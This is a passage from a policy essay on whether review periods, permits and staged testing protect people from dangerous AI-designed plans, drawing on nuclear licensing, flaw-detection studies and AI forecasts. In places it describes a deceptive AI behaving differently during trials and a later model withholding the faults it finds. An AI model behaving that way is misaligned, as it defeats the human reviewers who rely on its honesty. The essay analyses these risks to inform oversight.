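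The air conditioner comparison leaves out staged testing. People in the thirteenth century could have run the machine in an empty room and felt the cold air before they let it into a palace, all without understanding the physics. But staged testing works only if the plan behaves the same way in a trial as it does later, and a deceptive AI would have a strong reason to make sure that it didn't.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI could well take control from people permanently, but he calls the claim that people can't check its plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that in nearly every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. It takes thousands of engineers to develop a new computer chip, for instance, and far fewer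 to find out whether it works. Christiano also doubts that such a powerful AI would appear suddenly. He expects weaker systems to have greatly advanced human research by then, so reviewers would have better knowledge and tools than they have today.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, argues that checking work takes less effort than producing it when a limited test can settle the matter. Otherwise, the checker needs nearly the same competence as the author. Engineers can measure whether a power station produces 300 megawatts, but no single test shows that its design will never help anyone do harm.

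In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth considers things he has bought for his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. If he researched any of them in depth, he expects he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth fixing. He didn't notice it in the shop because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He expects people who hand difficult work to an AI to miss flaws in the same way. The example shows that buyers overlook flaws, but most of the products still do their job. A safety reviewer also has more time and a stronger reason to look for flaws than a person buying a carpet.

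### What more time adds under each view

In the detection model, the three writers differ mainly about d, the share of dangers that anyone could recognise. The table uses invented values of d because none of the writers has proposed a number. The review rate is 0.6 per year, as before.

| Share of recognisable dangers | Caught after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (close to Christiano) | 41% | 86% | 90% |
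| 0.3 (close to Wentworth) | 14% | 29% | 30% |
| 0.02 (close to Yudkowsky) | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

Losing four of the first five years of review would be a serious loss if Christiano is right. If Wentworth is right, better questions would help reviewers more than extra time. Doubling the share of dangers they can recognise to 0.6 would let reviewers catch 27% of dangers in a single year, nearly as many as in ten years with the old questions.

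If Yudkowsky is right, more time gives reviewers almost no help in finding the danger, and a clean review is hardly any evidence of safety. If 5% of plans are dangerous, then after five years in which no one finds a problem, the probability that a plan is dangerous falls to about 0.8% with Christiano's number but only to 4.9% with Yudkowsky's. Reviewers could refuse every plan they don't fully understand, as the NRC did with Oklo's application. That would keep people safe from those plans, but it would also rule out the powerful plans they wanted the AI for.

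Extra time could also matter if scientists used it to learn what the reviewers don't know. Testing an unfamiliar part of the design for a year, for example, might raise d itself.

### Experiments with planted flaws

No experiment has tested people against a superhuman planner, but several recent ones show how well people and current AI systems find flaws when someone knows where the flaws are.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote small programs with an AI coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained defects that the automatic checks missed, much as a permit review might miss a flaw in a plan. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

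Most participants looked beyond the automatic checks, but they often checked the wrong things. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but a defect made it ignore refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the example from the instructions would not. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only about half of the cases, and they misread it in five of those.

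Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they recognised the defect, at 10.8 minutes against 5.8. This seems to support allowing more time, but some of the difference probably went into fixing what they had found. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. They made extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better. Permit officials rarely get such feedback, because most of the faults they miss are discovered only years later or never.

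Deliberately hidden flaws seem to be harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with AI assistance fully identified only 17% of the flaws hidden in research projects, and that giving them 90 minutes instead of 30 helped slightly at best. The extra hour is very short compared with a permit review, so this doesn't show that an extra year wouldn't help. But it fits the view that deception lowers the share of dangers people can recognise, even though these flaws were hidden by an expert human rather than a superhuman AI.

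People may judge a plan better when somebody argues against it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical subject. At first 41% chose correctly, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief. After reading a debate between two AI systems, 58% chose correctly. People who heard from a single AI that argued for one side did not improve. This favours arrangements like the NRC's contested hearings, in which an opponent can answer the applicant. Still, 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

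AI reviewers now find many planted errors in scientific papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that the better systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, but it made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of its other comments were right. Running the same models three times found no additional errors, while combining different systems raised the total to 93. The study is a small preprint by a single author, but it suggests that adding a reviewer that works differently helps more than running the same one again.

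All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had deleted information from the papers, such as a statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured, and no system flagged the gap. This is close to Wentworth's problem of the question nobody asks. A form can help catch familiar omissions, because a missing answer leaves an empty box that even a tired official will notice.

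## How far AI and competition could shorten the sequence

AI can speed up a project only by shortening steps on its critical path, because time saved on any other step is spent waiting. The four reactors planned at Long Mott are a useful example because the owner and the regulator both published their schedules early.

### Halving the review at Long Mott

Long Mott Energy's *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application* (2025) asked the NRC to finish its review within 24 months. Building could then start in the first quarter of 2028 and end no later than 2033. The NRC accepted the application in May 2025 and issued the permit 18 months later. Counting to the end of 2033, the project takes 103 months, and the review made up about 17% of them. Halving the review would have saved

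9 / 103 ≈ 9%

of the total, provided that every later step moved forward by the same nine months.

Much more examination would have been lost. NRC's *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Schedule and Resource Estimate* (2025) put the work at about 28,500 staff hours and $1.3 million for contractors. Those hours are roughly what a dozen people working full time can do in 18 months. If the same people had stopped after nine months, they would have done half the work before construction began.

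Even nine months probably overstates the time saved. The permit arrived more than a year before construction was due to start, so the review was probably not on the critical path. The start may slip further. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow now speaks of building "later this decade".

| NRC review | Months saved if all later steps move up | Months saved if building starts in 2028 anyway | Staff hours |
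|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months, as planned | 0 | 0 | 28,500 |
| 9 months, same staff | 9 | 0 | 14,250 |
| 9 months, twice the staff | 9 | 0 | 28,500 |

An earlier permit might have persuaded Dow's board to decide a little sooner, but the company would still have had to finish the design.

Doubling the staff might not have halved the review. The application relied partly on regional data about the site, and the company promised more specific information in two batches, one by the end of 2025 and the other by mid-2026. A nine-month review would have ended in February 2026, before the second batch was due. The company expected the new data only to confirm what it had already said, and may have been right. But the decisive problem at Bodega Bay was in the ground. AI could have drafted the company's answers to the NRC's questions in an afternoon instead of the 30 days the schedule allowed, but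 people would still have had to collect the site data.

A Canadian project better shows what sets the pace after a regulator approves a project. Ontario Power Generation had held a construction licence for its first small reactor at Darlington since April 2025, but in November 2026 it said the reactor would miss its October 2030 target. Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026) reports that the utility blamed the supplier's unfinished engineering, which had delayed construction and purchasing. Chemical Processing adds that a shortage of suppliers and workers could slow small reactors in general.

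Using AI to speed up the detailed design could therefore save more time than using it to speed up the permit. It also carries some risk, because engineers find many of their own mistakes while they work out the details of a preliminary design, such as its pipes and cables.

### AI on both sides of the application

Companies and laboratories already use AI to write applications. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a system that assembles the engineering and safety reports for nuclear permits and licences, for people to check. Microsoft has since said that Aalo, a reactor start-up, cut the time it spends on permitting by 92% with such software. The figure comes from a seller and its customer, and covers only the applicant's work, not the NRC's.

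The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing PermitAI, a set of tools that search past environmental reviews and sort public comments. In 2024 the laboratory tested language models on questions about environmental impact statements. The models answered more accurately when a search tool first picked out the relevant passages than when they received the whole document. Those models are long out of date, and the test did not estimate how many months such tools could save.

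In 2025 the British government reported that its Consult tool had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. Officials working by hand would have needed far longer, but a faster AI would hardly shorten the job further because most of the time now goes to checking.

The FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa in June 2025. A reviewer who took part in a pilot said it let him do in minutes what used to take three days. In July, several employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies and that they had to double-check its output. Both accounts may be accurate, since a tool can summarize quickly and still be unreliable about sources. Neither shows how much sooner the agency decides on a drug.

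In a controlled experiment on more ordinary work, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases. Those who could use ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, and graders rated their work more highly. Testimonials are a poor substitute for such measurements. In a 2025 study by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. Newer tools probably do save programmers time, but people's impressions may be no more reliable than before.

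Good drafting software could make reviews safer as well as faster. Oklo's first application failed because information was missing, and a program can easily check whether an application covers every required topic. But the same program can write something plausible under each heading, and the official would then have to read closely to find what is missing.

### More applications than reviewers

Since September 2025, the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has accepted no more than six applications per scientist per year. It introduced the cap after noticing that some scientists were submitting more than 40 in a single round, most of them apparently written at least partly by AI. The cap protects reviewers' time without lowering their standards, but it may also exclude good applications.

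AI can multiply objections too. In Britain, a service called Objector charges £45 to write formal objections to a neighbour's building plans. Some will raise real problems that its customers could not have put into words, but officials have to read them all, including any that cite nonexistent court cases.

Physical projects are harder to multiply than grant proposals, because few people can pay for a reactor. But the NRC would not need many more to run short of staff. Thirty applications like Long Mott's at the same time would require nearly 400 full-time reviewers. Suppose AI halves the hours a proper review takes while the number of applications triples. The total work is then

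3 × 0.5 = 1.5

times what it was, and the same staff can do only two-thirds of it. Either the backlog grows or each application gets less attention than it needs.

### Whether institutions will hold the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if the technology improves quickly. Companies first have to build products around it, and then people and organisations have to change how they work.

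Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and production lines to benefit from electric motors. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since developers could expand each round of road tests only as far as safety allowed. An AI program can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself in a few hours, but a car can't safely learn by trial and error in traffic.

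Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a sepsis prediction tool made by the medical software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. They cite such failures as a reason hospitals and regulators move slowly with complicated models. They add that some knowledge requires experiments on people, and that societies probably won't allow a rapid increase in such experiments.

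This evidence applies better to the economy as a whole than to a single dangerous plan, because one impatient owner can go ahead even if most owners are slow and cautious. Electricity took four decades to change American factories, but Edison opened his first central station in New York in 1882, less than two years after he founded the company that built it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay published in 2026, disputes the choice of examples and argues that AI resembles smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread within years. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours on it. The essay objects that such surveys leave out companies that build AI directly into their own systems. It largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but attributes any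 delay to the institutions rather than to AI. This is a large concession to the buffer claim, because the buffer consists of slow institutions.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how governments might remove the delays. By 2028 in the scenario, the United States and China both have superhuman AI and each fears falling behind the other, so they set up special economic zones that exempt robot factories from the usual permits. The remaining delays are mostly physical, because people and robots still have to buy, move and assemble the machines. The historical model is the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making bombers and tanks.

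Governments have already taken some smaller steps like those in the fictional scenario. Germany skipped the environmental assessment for the terminal at Wilhelmshaven, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to authorise some test reactors itself, outside the NRC's licensing. In both cases officials were worried about a rival or a shortage. A private owner in a hurry may not wait for a special zone, as happened with the Colossus data centre.

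Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 that many people already use AI at work without waiting for their institutions to approve it. In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave much like earlier technologies until it can do nearly everything people can, and that a system that capable would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of the dispute over institutions is therefore about how capable AI will become, and when.

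In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, the best-known defenders of the slow-diffusion argument, replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but not their views on safety. Their reply, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes an exception for misuse, because attackers can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They never meant the argument about slow adoption to cover misuse, and rely on stronger defences against it instead.

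Competition can favor safety when customers and officials can see the harm and know who caused it. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, about a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, while its more cautious rival Waymo kept expanding. But a company whose plant slowly poisons groundwater may not lose business to a cleaner rival for many years.

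### The physical limits that remain

In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how fast the physical economy could grow once AI did all the thinking. They describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. They estimate that such a system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology. In the third stage, much later, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

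These estimates assume that AI can replace all human thinking, and they describe what is physically possible rather than what governments would permit. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years. Reviewers would then have to examine about a thousand times as many, even if each one still took as long to build.

Some delays can't shrink much, however clever the planner is. Concrete takes weeks to reach full strength, ships take weeks to cross an ocean, and a side effect that appears two months after an injection takes two months to observe. Queues for turbines and transformers could shrink a great deal if manufacturers built more factories. Shorter queues would reduce safety only slightly, because hardly anyone examines the plan while the buyer waits.

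The delays that AI and governments can remove most easily are therefore mostly in office work, where most of the examination takes place. The detection model gives a rough idea of how many more dangers could be missed. In the earlier example, a plan went through two years of review and six years of construction, and reviewers caught 47% of dangers. Suppose competition cuts the eight years to four.

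| How the four years are divided | P(caught) |
|---|---|
| Two years of review, two of construction | 44% |
| One year of review, three of construction | 32% |
| Six months of review, three and a half years of construction | 23% |

The owner gets the plant equally soon in all three cases. Governments that want faster projects lose much less protection by helping builders and manufacturers than by shortening the review. Unfortunately, shortening the review is quicker to do, since it can take a legislature only one vote, while training welders takes years.

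### A later AI reads the old plan

A plan that waits may also become safer, because AI improves in the meantime. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete at roughly one doubling every four months. The measure counts how long a skilled person would need for a task that the AI completes about half the time, mostly in software. If the trend continued through an 18-month review, there would be

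18 / 4 = 4.5

doublings. The tasks would become about 23 times as long (2⁴·⁵). An AI that can handle an hour's work when the company applies could handle about three working days' worth when the permit arrives. It might then trace every earthquake load at a plant back to its drawing, which nobody reviewing Diablo Canyon did.

Halving the wait to nine months would lose more than half of this improvement. It would leave time for 2.25 doublings, so tasks would become about five times as long instead of 23 times.

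In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Experts had been able to read the code all that time, so the extra years alone had not been enough to expose the flaw. But a programmer can confirm a software flaw within minutes by making the program crash, whereas an engineer told by an AI that a reactor's cooling system has a hidden fault may need weeks of calculation to check.

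The detection model can show what a second reading might be worth. Reviewers who work for 18 months at a rate of 0.6 per year catch 36% of dangers. They miss another 24% that they could have recognised, and the remaining 40% are beyond them. Suppose that a later AI finds half of the dangers they missed and a quarter of those they couldn't recognise. The total rises to

36 + 12 + 10 = 58%

An extra year of the original review would have brought the total only to 47%. Suppose the new AI shares most of the blind spots of the AI that wrote the plan and the people who reviewed it, and finds only a quarter of the missed dangers and a tenth of the others. The total is then 46%, no better than with the extra year, though the AI's review would be much quicker.

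An AI that can complete longer tasks will not necessarily detect a higher share of faults. It may be able to work for three days and still fail to check whether anyone could turn a generator into a bomb. If the newer system learned from the older one's output, it may also have inherited its mistakes. Using models from several developers would reduce this problem, and testing them with planted faults would show some of what they still miss. Deception is harder to guard against, since a later model might have its own reasons not to report the faults it finds.

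Anyone reviewing an application also needs the full documents. Long Mott's public application blacks out its cost estimates, and companies usually keep some technical details secret too. NRC staff can read those parts, but a university can't, even if it has a better AI.

Somebody must also check what the AI reports. If a second reading of a reactor application produced 200 warnings and an engineer spent two hours on each, the work would take 400 hours, or 1.4% of the hours the NRC planned for Long Mott. That is little enough work to repeat every year until the operators load the fuel. Checking would take much longer if most warnings required new calculations.

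Finding an error late doesn't help if nobody can act on it. If the permitting law of December 2026 lets agencies withdraw a permit only over new information, an owner's lawyers could argue that a contradiction between two old documents doesn't qualify. Legislators could avoid this by stating that a newly discovered error counts as new information even if the documents are old.

### What could replace the lost time

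Governments that shorten the sequence anyway can try to get the same protection in other ways. A budget of $4.3 billion gives a sense of scale, since the Energy Department has promised Long Mott up to $2.15 billion, half of the cost. The other figures below are rough illustrations.

Hiring more reviewers is by far the cheapest substitute. At about $300 an hour, close to the NRC's normal rate, 28,500 hours cost about $8.6 million. Contractors bring the total to about $10 million, less than a quarter of one percent of the budget. A second, independent team would cost another $10 million. Once the plant is finished, interest at 8% would come to almost $1 million a day, so the second team would be worth hiring if it prevented an eleven-day delay. But it takes time to develop experienced engineers, and the NRC has been losing them. A government that plans to shorten reviews three years from now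 would have to start training people now.

Staged exposure can reveal dangers that no reader of the plan would recognise, but it is expensive. Dow could run one of the four reactors for a year before starting the other three. The steam generator tubes at San Onofre wore through in less than a year, so a year-long trial would probably catch a similar fault. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the three idle reactors would lose roughly $95 million in electricity sales, and interest on them would add about $260 million if they were already built. Building one reactor first would avoid most of the interest, but the crews might leave for other projects before Dow needed them again. The trial also does little good if the harm appears only after 20 years, or only when there are thousands of copies.

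A fixed holding period sets a minimum time between the publication of a complete plan and the first irreversible step. It would protect people even if AI made every other stage instant, and it would give later AI systems a chance to read the plan. Its financial cost depends mostly on when it comes. If the owner has spent 5% of the $4.3 billion, a month of waiting costs about $1.4 million in interest. After construction, a month costs nearly $29 million. The public also waits longer for the power or the medicine, and the estimates of deaths from late drug approvals suggest that this can be much worse than the interest.

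A law that imposes a holding period would also have to make the files accessible and pay someone to read them during that time. If only one country imposes a holding period, it may lose projects to its neighbours. An international agreement would remove that disadvantage, but each government would have to trust the others to enforce it.

Officials could also keep the authority to stop a project after they approve it. This matters more when reviews are short, because more dangers will come to light afterwards. Lenders will charge for the risk of a stoppage. An extra half a percentage point on the whole $4.3 billion would cost the owner about $21 million a year. Officials can also abuse the power, as they did with the offshore wind companies in 2025. The government could limit both problems by compensating owners when it stops a project over a danger that turns out not to exist. Taxpayers would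 then pay for false alarms, which would give officials a reason to be careful but could also make them hesitate over real dangers.

None of this helps with plans that never pass through a permit office. In April 2025, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, proposed that governments strengthen defences in the period between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer", because everyone else can prepare while only a few leading companies have the capability. It starts when an AI becomes able to do something, whereas the safety buffer for a building starts when someone has a plan for it. Toner doesn't want to stop the capability from spreading, which she thinks would require very intrusive controls.

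The reply to Thompson recommends defending against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, tracking dangerous materials more tightly, and having trusted experts try to misuse AI to find the gaps. It recommends defending against cyberattacks by rewarding people who report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids that can't defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan think these measures would burden society much less than licensing AI models, but they admit that the work requires money and cooperation from many more organisations, and that the American government has so far done little of it.

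They also estimate that public models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. A hospital that has to replace its computers, or a DNA supplier that has to install new screening software, may need longer. Both would have to start before anyone had shown the danger was real, and pay for defences against some attacks that never come.
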